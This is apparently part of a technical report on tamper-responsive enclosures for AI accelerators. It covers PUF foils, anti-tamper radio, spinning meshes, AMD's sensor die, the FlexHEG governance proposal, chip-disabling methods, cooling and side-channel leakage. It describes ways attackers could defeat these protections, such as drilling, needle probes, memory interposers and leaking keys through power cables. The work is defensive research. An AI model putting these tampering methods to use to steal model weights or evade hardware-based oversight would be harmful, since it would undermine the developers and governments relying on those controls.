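The meshes in IBM's cards and the ENFORCER need a battery, and the electronics inside them produce at most about 150 watts of heat. Researchers have built prototypes that try to remove one or both of these limits, using foils that generate a key, radio signals inside an ordinary chassis, or a spinning mesh. AMD has announced chips with a sensor bonded to the silicon, but does not expect to produce them in volume until 2028.

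### Foils that generate a key

Unlike an ordinary HSM, a device with a physically unclonable function (PUF) doesn't have to store its key. A PUF is a measurement of random manufacturing variation, and the device calculates its key from this measurement each time it starts. If someone damages the measured object, even while the device has no power, the device can no longer calculate the same key.

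Researchers in Germany and Singapore turned the protective foil around a circuit board into a PUF. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions. B-TREPID is an envelope of 18.5 by 9 centimetres that wraps around a small case. The later version, COVER, has separate covers for the top and bottom of a board. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues measured 115 top covers, each 14 centimetres square, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. They made the covers with a standard process for flexible circuit boards, whereas IBM's mesh requires specialised manufacturing.

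Each cover has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, with tracks 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart. The layers cross to form 256 capacitors of about 50 picofarads each. Manufacturing leaves the tracks slightly uneven, so the capacitances vary unpredictably. A circuit under the cover compares the capacitors in pairs and measures 128 differences, none larger than about 0.3% of the capacitance. It rounds these differences to fixed steps and turns them into a key, which decrypts the device's firmware and other secrets.

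Immler and colleagues designed the cover to detect holes at least 0.3 millimetres across, in line with a payment industry requirement and the track spacing in IBM's mesh. A drill that thin can cut only about 4.5 millimetres deep, and the top of the cover is 7.4 millimetres above the board, so they expect a real attacker to need a hole at least 0.5 millimetres across. They aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, not Level 4.

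### Telling a warm foil from a damaged one

Temperature also changes the capacitances. Garb and colleagues analysed data from covers at temperatures between −20°C and 60°C. The differences that form the key typically vary by about 30 femtofarads, and measurement noise is 1.7 femtofarads. But heating a cover from 20°C to 60°C shifted most of the differences by up to 9 femtofarads and some by as much as 20. These shifts remained after a correction that removes changes shared by a whole group of electrodes.

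The device uses an error-correcting code to get the same key every time. The code can't distinguish errors caused by heat from those caused by a drill, so if it tolerates large temperature changes, it may also correct the errors from a small hole and give the attacker the correct key. A 0.3-millimetre drill destroys two electrodes in the B-TREPID envelope, which removes about 80 of its estimated 560 bits of randomness.

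Garb and colleagues addressed this with a wiretap code, which corrects ordinary noise but is meant to reveal almost nothing to someone whose measurements are somewhat worse. In simulations, it provided 100 bits of security, so an attacker who had drilled through the foil would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. Designers of cryptographic systems usually aim for at least 128 bits.

Reaching 128 bits would take a foil that provides more than the existing cover's 128 measurements. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated that one practical scenario needs at least 459 measurements, and showed that 1,400 would be enough under their assumptions about the attacker. They also proved that one earlier implementation must either leak information about the key through its stored correction data or be insecure in some other way.

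An eight-GPU AI server has a surface of about two square metres, enough for roughly 100 of these covers, so a foil around it would have room for many more measurements. But if they were all combined into one key, a small hole would damage a much smaller share of the total and be harder to distinguish from noise. A designer could instead derive a separate key from each cover and require all the keys to start the server. If each key failed once in a million starts, the server would fail to start about once in 10,000 attempts.

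### Why the foil also needs a faster sensor

A PUF protects a device that is switched off. Once the device has started, the key and the data it decrypts are in memory, and damaging the foil doesn't remove them. The device therefore needs a sensor that runs continuously and triggers erasure, as in a conventional HSM.

Measuring all the capacitance differences takes about 50 milliseconds, and calculating the key takes additional time. A drill would barely advance during the measurement, but a faster intrusion might reach the circuits before it finishes. Immler and colleagues therefore added a quicker check for broken or shorted electrodes, which alternates with the capacitance measurements. The device also compares each new measurement with the previous one and with the value at startup, and erases the secrets in its working memory if a reading changes too much.

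For an AI developer, the foil would be most useful while a server is in transit or storage. A server could encrypt the weights on its drives with a key derived from the foil, and a thief who cut into the unplugged server would destroy that key. The foil would need no battery, and the cold of an aircraft hold would not have to trigger an erasure. Protecting the weights in a running server's HBM would still depend on the faster sensor and on how quickly the server could clear its memory.

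A closed foil blocks the air that cools an ordinary GPU server, and the prototypes have no passage for coolant pipes. Heat conduction through the foil is a smaller problem, because the foil is only 0.24 millimetres thick and about half of that is copper. If an eight-GPU server's heat spread evenly over the surface, the temperature difference across the plastic layers would be only about 5°C, though a protective resin over the foil would increase it.

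GPUs would also heat the foil unevenly, and the correction for shared temperature changes would handle that less well. The foil's measurements would drift from their startup values as the server went from a cold start to full load. The designer would have to allow larger changes before an alarm, so an attacker could disturb the foil more without triggering it.

### Radio waves inside the chassis

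A metal chassis reflects radio waves, and anything that moves inside it changes the pattern of reflections. An anti-tamper radio uses this to detect intrusion. One antenna inside the chassis sends a signal, another receives it, and a monitor compares the received signal with a reference recorded when the machine was known to be intact. A few antennas can cover a space that would otherwise need a large mesh.

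In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) tested the method with a robot that pushed metal needles through holes in the lid of an enclosure. They first used an empty aluminium box, then a working Dell server, about 9 centimetres high, with its fans running. The server test lasted ten days, and the researchers switched the processors between idle and full load every few hours.

| Enclosure | Measuring equipment | Needle diameter | Depth | Result |
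|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | Laboratory analyser | 0.1 mm | 16 mm | Reliable detection |
| Running server | Laboratory analyser | 1 mm | 40 mm | 114 to 116 of 117 positions detected |
| Running server | Radio chips costing under $5 each | 1 mm | 40 mm | 90 to 108 of 117 positions detected |

The server experiment produced no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the alarm threshold afterwards to exclude them. A product would need a threshold fixed in advance. Ten days on one machine is also a short test for a data centre, since 1,000 servers accumulate ten days of operation in about 15 minutes. An operator would need a far lower false alarm rate than this experiment could measure.

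The detection rates also leave out about 50 of the 170 positions where needles could enter the server, because the radio worked poorly there. Most of these were in an area that the antennas didn't cover well, which more antennas might fix. A harder problem is that the radio is least sensitive near the chassis walls. In the empty box, a 0.3-millimetre needle had no clear effect until it was about 10 millimetres deep. A server's motherboard sits close to the bottom of the chassis, so someone drilling from below might reach it undetected.

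Switching on the fans changed the signal sharply, but the signal then stayed fairly stable. Changes in processor load and temperature had a slower effect that followed the load cycle. To reduce false alarms, Staat and colleagues recorded 300 normal measurements under varying load and ignored the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

The clearest advantage of this method over a closed mesh or foil is that it allows ventilation. The holes in the lid were 2.5 millimetres wide, much smaller than the radio's wavelengths of 3 to 14 centimetres, and barely affected the signal. Ordinary vents of similar size should also be acceptable, so air could flow through the server as usual. Larger openings for cables or coolant pipes would probably need metal shielding.

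The prototype was slow. One measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory analyser and 700 milliseconds with the cheap chips, and Staat and colleagues averaged ten at a time. An alarm could therefore take about 2.5 or 7 seconds, long enough for a drill to advance several millimetres. They had not optimised for speed and expected further engineering to shorten the delay.

A memory interposer should be easier to detect than a needle, because it is much larger and the attacker has to open the chassis to insert it. The radio would need a battery to detect this while the server was unplugged, and Staat and colleagues say the system must treat any loss of power as a possible attack. Unlike a sealed mesh, the chassis can be opened for repairs, after which a technician records a new reference. The server would have to restrict who can record a reference, or an attacker could install an interposer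 and record the altered chassis as normal.

The experiments did not test drilling into a live server, or plastic needles carrying very thin wires, which might disturb the radio waves less. An eight-GPU server would also be harder to monitor than the Dell, because it produces far more heat, needs stronger airflow and contains large metal heatsinks that could block the signal. The radio could fit around such a server without changes to its cooling, but nobody has shown that it would detect a careful attacker there without frequent false alarms.

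### A mesh that spins

An inertial HSM protects a cheap, coarse mesh by keeping it in motion. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) proposed spinning the mesh around a stationary computer at 500 to 1,000 revolutions per minute. An attacker who wants to bridge the mesh's conductors has to stop the mesh or work on it while it moves.

An accelerometer on the spinning part detects any attempt to stop it. At 1,000 rpm, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis undergoes about 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed reduces this to a quarter, which even a basic sensor can detect. Götte and Scheuermann tested a sensor made for cars and found that its readings were within 0.5% of the expected values at speeds above 300 rpm.

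To work on the moving mesh, an attacker would need a tool that rotates with it. To keep the tool over the same 5-millimetre patch for ten seconds, they would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 0.05 rpm. Because the mesh moves while the computer inside stays still, they would also have to remove a large section of the mesh before they could hold a probe against the computer.

The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, computers about the size of a bank card. Götte and Scheuermann used ordinary circuit boards for the mesh, a hobby drone motor and a 6-millimetre brass tube as the shaft. They don't give a total price, but say a university electronics laboratory could build such a device from standard parts. The prototype exceeded 1,000 rpm, although it vibrated and they had to clamp it to a workbench.

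The researchers tested the mechanics and electronics but did not try to break in. They ran the accelerometer tests without the vertical strips that complete the mesh. Their argument that a rotating attack tool would be impractical is plausible, but it rests on their judgement of how hard the tool would be to build.

The design's main attraction for AI hardware is airflow. The mesh only has to sweep past every point once per revolution, so it can have long gaps that let air through. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a processor sealed behind 5 millimetres of heat-conducting resin could produce about 30 watts, close to the 23 watts of IBM's 4770, compared with a theoretical 600 watts under an ordinary processor cooler. The 30-watt estimate assumes that all the heat passes through a patch 5 centimetres square, so spreading the heat with a metal plate could raise it.

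HIIG's *Digitale Autonomie zurückgewinnen* (2022), a blog post from the Berlin institute where the researchers worked, says that an inertial HSM offers about 100 times the space, processing power and cooling of a conventional one. The prototype is far too small to demonstrate this, so the figure describes what the design could allow. *Can’t touch this*, a slide presentation about the project by Götte and Scheuermann, lists a high-power prototype for server racks under future work.

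An eight-GPU server would need a large drum. NVIDIA's B200 system is about 48 centimetres wide and 44 centimetres high, so a drum spinning around the server's long axis would need a diameter of at least 66 centimetres, which is wider than a typical 60-centimetre server cabinet. The drum could spin more slowly than the prototype, because the acceleration at its edge would reach 100 times gravity at about 520 rpm. But it would need careful balancing and bearings that last for years.

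Cables are a more serious problem. Power and data enter through a hollow shaft. The mesh has to leave an opening around the shaft, and it moves slowly there. Götte and Scheuermann accepted this weak point in the prototype and suggested protecting it with a second rotating disc inside the first mesh. A 14-kilowatt server would need thick power cables, many network connections and perhaps coolant pipes. The shaft would have to be much wider than 6 millimetres, and the opening would be harder to defend.

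The mesh must also keep spinning when the server is unplugged. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the motor would draw about 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would last ten hours and a two-day delivery would need five to ten of them. A drum for a GPU server would probably need more. By comparison, IBM's sensors can run for years on two coin cells. The advantage of the spinning design is that a technician can stop the drum and repair the computer, if the owner authorises it and then checks the device's cryptographic identity.

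The researchers have since worked on monitoring the mesh more precisely. Their method, reported in *High Fidelity Security Mesh* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026), detected every attack in their tests, including contact with an oscilloscope probe and fine soldering. If it also causes few false alarms, it could make a stationary mesh of ordinary circuit boards more useful.

### AMD's sensor on the back of the chip

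A chip's transistors lie near the front of the silicon, under many layers of wiring. An attacker coming from the front must get through this wiring, which may include a protective mesh. The back is mostly plain silicon, which an attacker can thin to reach the transistors. Staat and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used this route to get around a chip's tamper detection.

In November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 chips with protection against physical attacks. These chips combine processors, AI circuits and logic that customers can reprogram. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces AMD's press release, says that AMD bonds a second die to the main one. The second die covers the entire back of the chip and contains sensors to detect attacks. If someone tampers with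 or removes this die, the chip will not start.

Refusing to start protects secrets that the chip would otherwise decrypt during startup. It would not protect data already in memory if someone attacked the chip while it was running. AMD says the protection die detects attacks, but the announcement doesn't say whether detection immediately erases keys or how long erasure would take. It also gives no test results, such as the smallest probe the sensors can detect.

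The chips have an additional detector for attempts to induce faults through the supply voltage, which can detect disturbances on two power supplies at once. AMD has also added a sensor for ageing in memory cells to help protect keys. The press release doesn't explain how this works, but ageing allowed attackers to recover old keys from the security module Anderson described.

AMD has announced this protection for three Versal chips, but not for its data-centre AI accelerators. It expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and to produce the chips in volume in the first half of 2028. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. The most powerful chip can perform up to 369 trillion AI operations per second, less than a fifth of what an H100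 can do at the same 8-bit precision.

Heat would not necessarily prevent AMD from using a similar die on an accelerator. GPUs usually release most of their heat through the back of the silicon, where the protection die would sit, but silicon conducts heat well. A 0.1-millimetre layer of silicon over an H100-sized die would add less than 1°C at 700 watts, not counting the effect of the bond between the layers. The sensors would still have to work reliably at a GPU's operating temperature and despite its electrical noise.

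Such a die would make it harder to probe the GPU from behind, but the HBM stacks beside it would need their own protection. An accelerator with this sensor could go into an ordinary server without changes to the server's cables or airflow, but the sensor would not detect an interposer on the CPU's memory.

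## FlexHEG: the proposal to seal AI accelerators

An HSM protects its owner's secrets from other people. Since 2024, a group of AI governance researchers has proposed sealed accelerators that would also restrict their owners, an idea they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Its main purpose is to check how people use accelerators and to enforce rules for AI development if governments agree on them. The enclosure therefore has to keep out the hardware's owner.

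The idea first appeared in a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which set two conditions. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without making the device permanently inoperable, and the people who set the rules should be able to change them without replacing the hardware. The memo expressed the hope of having convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

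*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a first design in the same month. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, commissioned a longer study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

### What the sealed processor checks

FlexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small computer with a published design, monitors the accelerator and can block it. A secure enclosure stops the owner from altering or disconnecting this processor.

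Suppose several governments agreed to limit how much computation a developer could use to train one model. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour for strict rules, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The processor counts its accelerator's operations and attaches the count to any data it sends to other accelerators. It also keeps a separate count for every accelerator that has contributed to its data.

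The separate counts prevent the system from counting the same work twice. For example, one accelerator might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, the first would add the second's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two had performed only 3,000 operations.

Petrie and Aarne suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card, because the card already handles traffic between servers and can be replaced with one from another company. But GPUs in the same NVIDIA rack exchange most of their data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. A processor in the card could therefore check what leaves a rack more easily than what happens inside it.

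Changing the rules would require a minimum number of authorised parties to sign new software. Owners might not install it, so each accelerator would also need a new licence every few months. The licence would specify the oldest software version allowed, and the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if the licence ran out.

### Why theft and evasion need different responses

Someone who steals model weights can buy accelerators elsewhere, so the enclosure has to make the weights unreadable, usually by erasing a key. It matters little to the developer if the thief's GPU still works, as long as the weights can't be recovered from it.

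An owner who wants to evade a usage rule needs the accelerator to keep working without the guarantee processor. They may already have the model weights, in which case erasing the accelerator's memory would only delay them while they reloaded it. The enclosure therefore has to leave the accelerator unable to compute if someone tampers with it. Dalrymple, who helped write the 2024 design, told an audience that hardware under physical attack should "fail bricked" (Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*).

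Petrie and Aarne note that a thief might need to break only one device, whereas an owner evading a licensing rule might need to break thousands or millions. If a laboratory could defeat an enclosure for $100,000, that would be a small price for a frontier model's weights, but defeating the enclosures on 10,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion.

Some rules don't need a tamper response. If governments only want to verify past behaviour, and inspectors can visit, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough. A government that wants to cheat while appearing to honour a treaty has to avoid leaving traces. Traces wouldn't deter a government that openly abandons the treaty, and only disabling the hardware would stop it from using the accelerators.

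Erasing a key can sometimes disable an accelerator too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests deleting a key that the GPU needs to start. But if the key only decrypts the GPU's firmware, an attacker who obtains one decrypted copy could use it to revive many devices. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak that copy. Deleting calibration data that differs from chip to chip would be harder to undo.

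Disabling the GPU doesn't reliably protect the weights, because data in the HBM stacks can remain briefly after the GPU die is destroyed. A device that has to both protect weights and enforce rules should erase its secrets before disabling itself.

### Ways to disable an accelerator

**Overvoltage.** Capacitors inside the enclosure could charge during normal operation and, after an alarm, release a voltage high enough to destroy the accelerator's circuits. This requires no change to the chip, so a manufacturer could add it to existing designs. The capacitors would have to sit close to the chip, where an attacker couldn't disconnect them first. Tests would also have to show that the surge destroys the processor and not just replaceable parts of its power supply.

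An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently when it receives a high voltage. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of them across the chip, and closing them would disable circuits such as multipliers. Antifuses can only be built into a new chip. Petrie and colleagues left open whether an attacker could repair the connections quickly with an automated focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale.

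A visibly shattered or burnt chip leaves little doubt that it can't be used again. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported that small commercial charges costing about $9 each destroyed a GPU in some arrangements and failed in others. Permit requirements and safety risks are obstacles to using them.

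The 2024 memo suggests that destruction could start automatically when the backup power runs out. An attacker would then gain nothing by draining the battery, but a neglected battery would have the same effect as an attack, as with IBM's cards.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a less destructive option. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple function that the chip needs, such as directing data left or right.

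When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it out with a licence request. An authorised party signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before increasing its allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none is left. An old licence can't be reused because the next request contains a different number.

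Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the circuits next to them. The blocks need no tamper sensor or battery, because the chip stops by default. But they wouldn't erase the weights, so they would help against unauthorised use much more than against theft.

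| Option | Possible on existing chips | Needs a tamper alarm | Effect of a false alarm or missed licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage | Yes | Yes | Accelerator destroyed | Making sure the damage is complete |
| Antifuses | No | Yes | Accelerator permanently disabled | Ruling out large-scale repair |
| Physical destruction | Yes | Yes | Accelerator destroyed | Permits and safety |
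| Embedded off-switches | No | No | Accelerator stops until it gets a new licence | Protecting the keys that sign licences |

### Chip, board, tray or rack

The enclosure could surround anything from one chip to a whole rack. Petrie and colleagues originally favoured a separate enclosure for each accelerator, with its memory and guarantee processor inside. The next table compares four possible boundaries, using NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack as an example. Each compute tray in that rack holds two boards, each with two GPUs and a CPU.

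| Boundary | Attack surface | What must be encrypted on leaving | Repair | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Smallest; an attacker needs specialised tools to get inside | NVLink, PCIe and any other link to the board | Replace the accelerator | Longest, because the chip has to change |
| Board | Enclosure wall, connectors and cooling; two GPUs per enclosure | NVLink and network traffic | Replace the board | Shorter, but each board needs its own design |
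| Tray | Larger wall; four GPUs per enclosure | NVLink traffic to the switches, and network traffic | Replace the tray, or open it at an authorised facility | Shorter still, because trays have standard sizes |
| Rack | About nine square metres of wall; 72 GPUs per enclosure | Network traffic only | Include spare GPUs, or allow authorised opening | Probably shortest |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to include a change to the chip or its circuit board in all leading designs. Older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. If a retrofit proved straightforward, they think deployment could take two to four years.

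A smaller boundary leaves more wires outside, so it requires more encryption. Petrie and Aarne assumed about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. At that rate, an H100 would use about 3% of its computing power to encrypt all its NVLink traffic and 11% to encrypt its HBM traffic. Dedicated circuits should be more efficient, and NVIDIA already includes them for NVLink in Blackwell. HBM traffic would need encryption only if the boundary enclosed the GPU die but not the memory stacks.

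NVLink switches can do some calculations on the data passing through them, such as adding up results from several GPUs. A switch needs the keys to do this with encrypted traffic, so it needs protection as well. An enclosure around the rack would include the switches, but one around a tray would leave them outside.

A large enclosure, such as a sealed rack of 72 GPUs, gives an attacker more for each break-in, which weakens the argument that mass evasion would be too expensive. But small enclosures don't completely contain the damage from a break-in. In the encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne propose, an accelerator shares one key with every device it sends data to. An attacker who extracts the keys from one device could therefore read all outgoing traffic from any accelerator that sends data to it, including weights in transit.

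Small enclosures make repairs easier, since a technician can replace a faulty accelerator without opening its enclosure. If a whole rack is sealed, the operator could include spare GPUs to keep it running after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where chips pass data to their neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes around it.

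If accelerators are sealed after manufacture, someone could also divert them before they reach the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing components, so that a chip won't work with parts it hasn't been paired with. They cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, which suggests that people will take accelerators apart if it is profitable.

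These boundaries can be combined. Attacking a package requires bulky equipment such as a focused ion beam, and a sealed tray or rack would make it harder to bring that equipment near a running chip.

Some researchers would leave the accelerators unsealed and monitor their connections instead. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the data entering and leaving a cluster. The operator keeps the data so that an inspector can later compare it with the hashes. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send out only about 40 GB of model responses per second, so off-the-shelf hardware could keep up. The gateway would be much easier to seal and cool than an accelerator. It could help governments verify a treaty, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening a server and taking the weights.

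### Getting the heat out

Petrie and Aarne give a maximum of 1,200 watts for a B200, compared with 1,000 watts for the version in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. In the two basic arrangements they describe, the enclosure either passes between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows, or surrounds both.

A layer under the cold plate would keep the enclosure small and leave the plumbing outside, but all the heat would have to cross the layer in a very small area. If a B200 running at 1,200 watts shed its heat through 16 square centimetres of silicon, the COVER foil, which contains about 0.12 millimetres of plastic, would add more than 400°C to the chip's temperature. A millimetre of copper would add only about 2°C, not counting the joints between layers.

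Petrie and colleagues similarly calculated a temperature difference of 42°C across a copper wall two centimetres thick over a 700-watt chip. At 1,200 watts through the same area, the difference would be about 73°C. Real copper would perform better because it would also spread the heat sideways, but the wall would still need to be thin. Copper also can't detect a drill by itself. A sensor bonded to a thin piece of silicon, like the one AMD has announced for its Versal chips, seems the most promising way to combine detection with good heat conduction.

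An air-cooled enclosure needs openings, and Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam. Air could pass through, but there would be no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors inside would detect changes in the foam's shape. A 14-kilowatt server needs about 0.8 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 15°C, so the fans would have to push hard to overcome the foam's resistance. Dust could gradually clog the foam and perhaps alter the radio signal.

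Water carries heat much better than air, so liquid cooling needs smaller openings in the wall. A 1,200-watt chip needs about 1.7 litres of water per minute if the water warms by 10°C. A tube six millimetres wide could carry this at about one metre per second, and the chip needs a second tube for the return flow. Each tube is still 20 times as wide as the smallest hole that COVER's designers wanted to detect. For a rack of 72 such chips, the pipes would be about five centimetres wide.

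An attacker could drain a pipe and push a thin tool through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a barrier that lets liquid through, similar to the foam. Sensors along the pipe might also detect a tool or a sudden loss of pressure, though the system would have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary leak.

Coolant could instead circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall. No pipe from outside would then lead directly to the chip. An attacker entering through the outer loop would have to cut through the exchanger's metal plates, which sensors could monitor.

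The closed loop has the clearest security advantage of the four, but it needs a pump inside the sealed area, where a technician can't replace it. The exchanger also takes up space and makes the inner coolant a few degrees warmer than the outer. Both problems are easier to manage in a rack, which has room for a spare pump, than on a single board.

### Power and network cables

A GPU's processor runs at roughly one volt, so a GPU that draws 1,200 watts needs more than 1,000 amps. The converters that produce this current sit on the circuit board beside the package. If the enclosure covers only the package, an attacker can reach the converters and disturb the voltage to induce faults. An enclosure around the board or anything larger can contain the converters and take in power at a higher voltage. At 48 volts, the same GPU needs only about 25 amps, which a single pair of cables can carry.

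Power cables can also carry information out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week paper study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an experiment in which software leaked 1,000 bits per second by varying a processor's power use. Purpose-built hardware could send millions of bits per second over the same cables. Commercial filters remove fast signals but must let through the slow changes of the power supply itself, so the study suggests adding random electrical noise to hide any signals that remain.

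The study proposes a metal enclosure around eight racks and estimates that the parts for all its defences would come to less than 1% of the cluster's cost. The enclosure has doors for maintenance and relies on guards and inspections, so it isn't tamper-responsive. Cables, coolant and air enter through channels with at least two right-angle bends, which keep radio signals from escaping. The bends would also stop a rigid probe, although a flexible one might get around them.

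MIRI would accept a leak of a few thousand bits per second, because smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years. That limit may be acceptable for enforcing usage rules, but it wouldn't protect keys. At 1,000 bits per second, malicious software could send out a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, and an attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt them.

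Optical network cables are less of a problem. Glass fibre doesn't conduct electricity, so it can't bring in a voltage pulse, and encryption protects the data it carries. But much of the NVLink traffic inside an NVL72 runs over copper cables. An enclosure around each tray would need an opening for them, which is another reason to enclose the whole rack.

### What anyone has built

By late 2026, no one appeared to have published a test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around a data-centre accelerator running at full power. The public prototypes mostly test other parts of the FlexHEG proposal.

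Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it spent on the AI processor. They didn't intend the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail, which could help identify what kind of work the accelerator is doing. This prototype would test the monitoring but not the enclosure.

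TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware, intended to stop attackers from stealing weights or disabling rules built into chips. It has recruited engineers to design sensor layers and prototypes. No results from attacks on its enclosures appear to be public. Another group, with philanthropic funding, has shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at security events, also without published attack results. It is unconfirmed whether ARIA has paid for a physical enclosure as well as the 2025 study.

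Progress has been slow partly because Petrie and Aarne put tamper evidence ahead of tamper resistance, which they expected companies to develop commercially to protect model weights. They outlined a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, beginning with a tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could adopt within one to three years. They aimed for large-scale deployment in 2027, which now looks very unlikely for a tamper-responsive design.

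No agreed test exists for such an enclosure, either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion to the technical study, identifies the lack of standards for tamper protection suited to AI chips as an obstacle to requiring such protection. FIPS 140-3 Level 4 is the obvious starting point, but it would need additions to cover high power, liquid cooling and the deliberate disabling of a chip.

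### Whether it would stop a state

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG, thought it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne were more pessimistic. They thought that states "can likely compromise" these enclosures, though the cost per device was hard to estimate.

They cite no successful physical attack on a Level 4 device. They mention an attack on the older IBM 4758, but those attackers obtained the key through the card's software. Their judgement seems to rest on the resources a state could devote to an attack.

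A state might also weaken the enclosure while it is being designed. If several governments helped design the hardware, as a treaty might require, one of them could introduce a flaw that only it knew how to exploit. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

Proponents of flexHEG argue that it only has to make the expense and risk of cheating outweigh the benefit. Inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers would add to the risk of being caught. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that attackers would have to start again with each new design, because operators replace accelerators every few years. This reasoning works fairly well for usage rules, because a state would have to modify thousands of devices to evade them. It is much less reassuring for model weights, because a successful attack on one accelerator could be enough to steal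 them.

### Why owners might refuse

Few companies would willingly buy an accelerator that can destroy itself. False alarms are the most immediate concern, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate could disrupt training in a large cluster. If each accelerator had one false alarm every 1,000 years, an operator with 100,000 of them would lose about two a week.

Owners would also worry about who else could trigger the mechanism. An enemy who could set off the tamper response remotely could disable an entire data centre, and a government involved in the design could include a hidden command that did the same. O'Gara and colleagues compare the likely reaction to the one that met the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept that chip from being widely adopted.

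Dalrymple proposes limits on what the hardware may do. It should never help an authority spy on the owner, whatever software updates it receives, and it should restrict computation only under published policies. It should also work without sending any data out. Publishing the design would let owners check some of these limits, although they would still have to trust that the chips they received matched the published design.

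Another safeguard would be a basic set of rules that no later update could remove. An owner who objected to new restrictions could always return to these rules, perhaps with slower performance. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if someone found a security flaw in this permanent version, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation. Stronger protection against future rules therefore makes the enforcement mechanism harder to repair.

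*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that governments require tamper response on accelerators exported to places where an untrusted government might seize them, or include tamper protection in security standards for data centres. Even without a requirement, developers have a reason to accept an enclosure that erases model weights when someone tampers with it, because it protects their property. They would gain much less from one that disables the accelerator to enforce a rule against them, so that part of flexHEG would probably depend on regulation.

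## Tamper switches and guarded rooms: Apple's AI servers and the SL5 standard

Tamper-responsive enclosures for powerful accelerators are still at an early stage, so AI server operators today have to protect their hardware in other ways. Apple inspects its servers in the factory and again on delivery, and fits each one with a tamper switch. SL5, a draft standard for AI developers, relies mainly on a guarded, shielded room, but also calls for chipmakers to protect accelerators against tampering.

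### Apple's checks between factory and data centre

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the system Apple uses to answer requests that need a larger AI model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 announcement of the system, describes servers built around Apple's own chips, each of which includes a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds keys. Apple plans for a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server who may be able to extract data while the server is processing it. NVIDIA's white papers put such attacks out of scope.

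In the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates the tamper switch. The images record what the inside looked like before sealing, and the switch should show whether anyone has opened the server since. Apple doesn't specify in the announcement whether the images are photographs or X-rays. X-rays are better at showing a part hidden under another.

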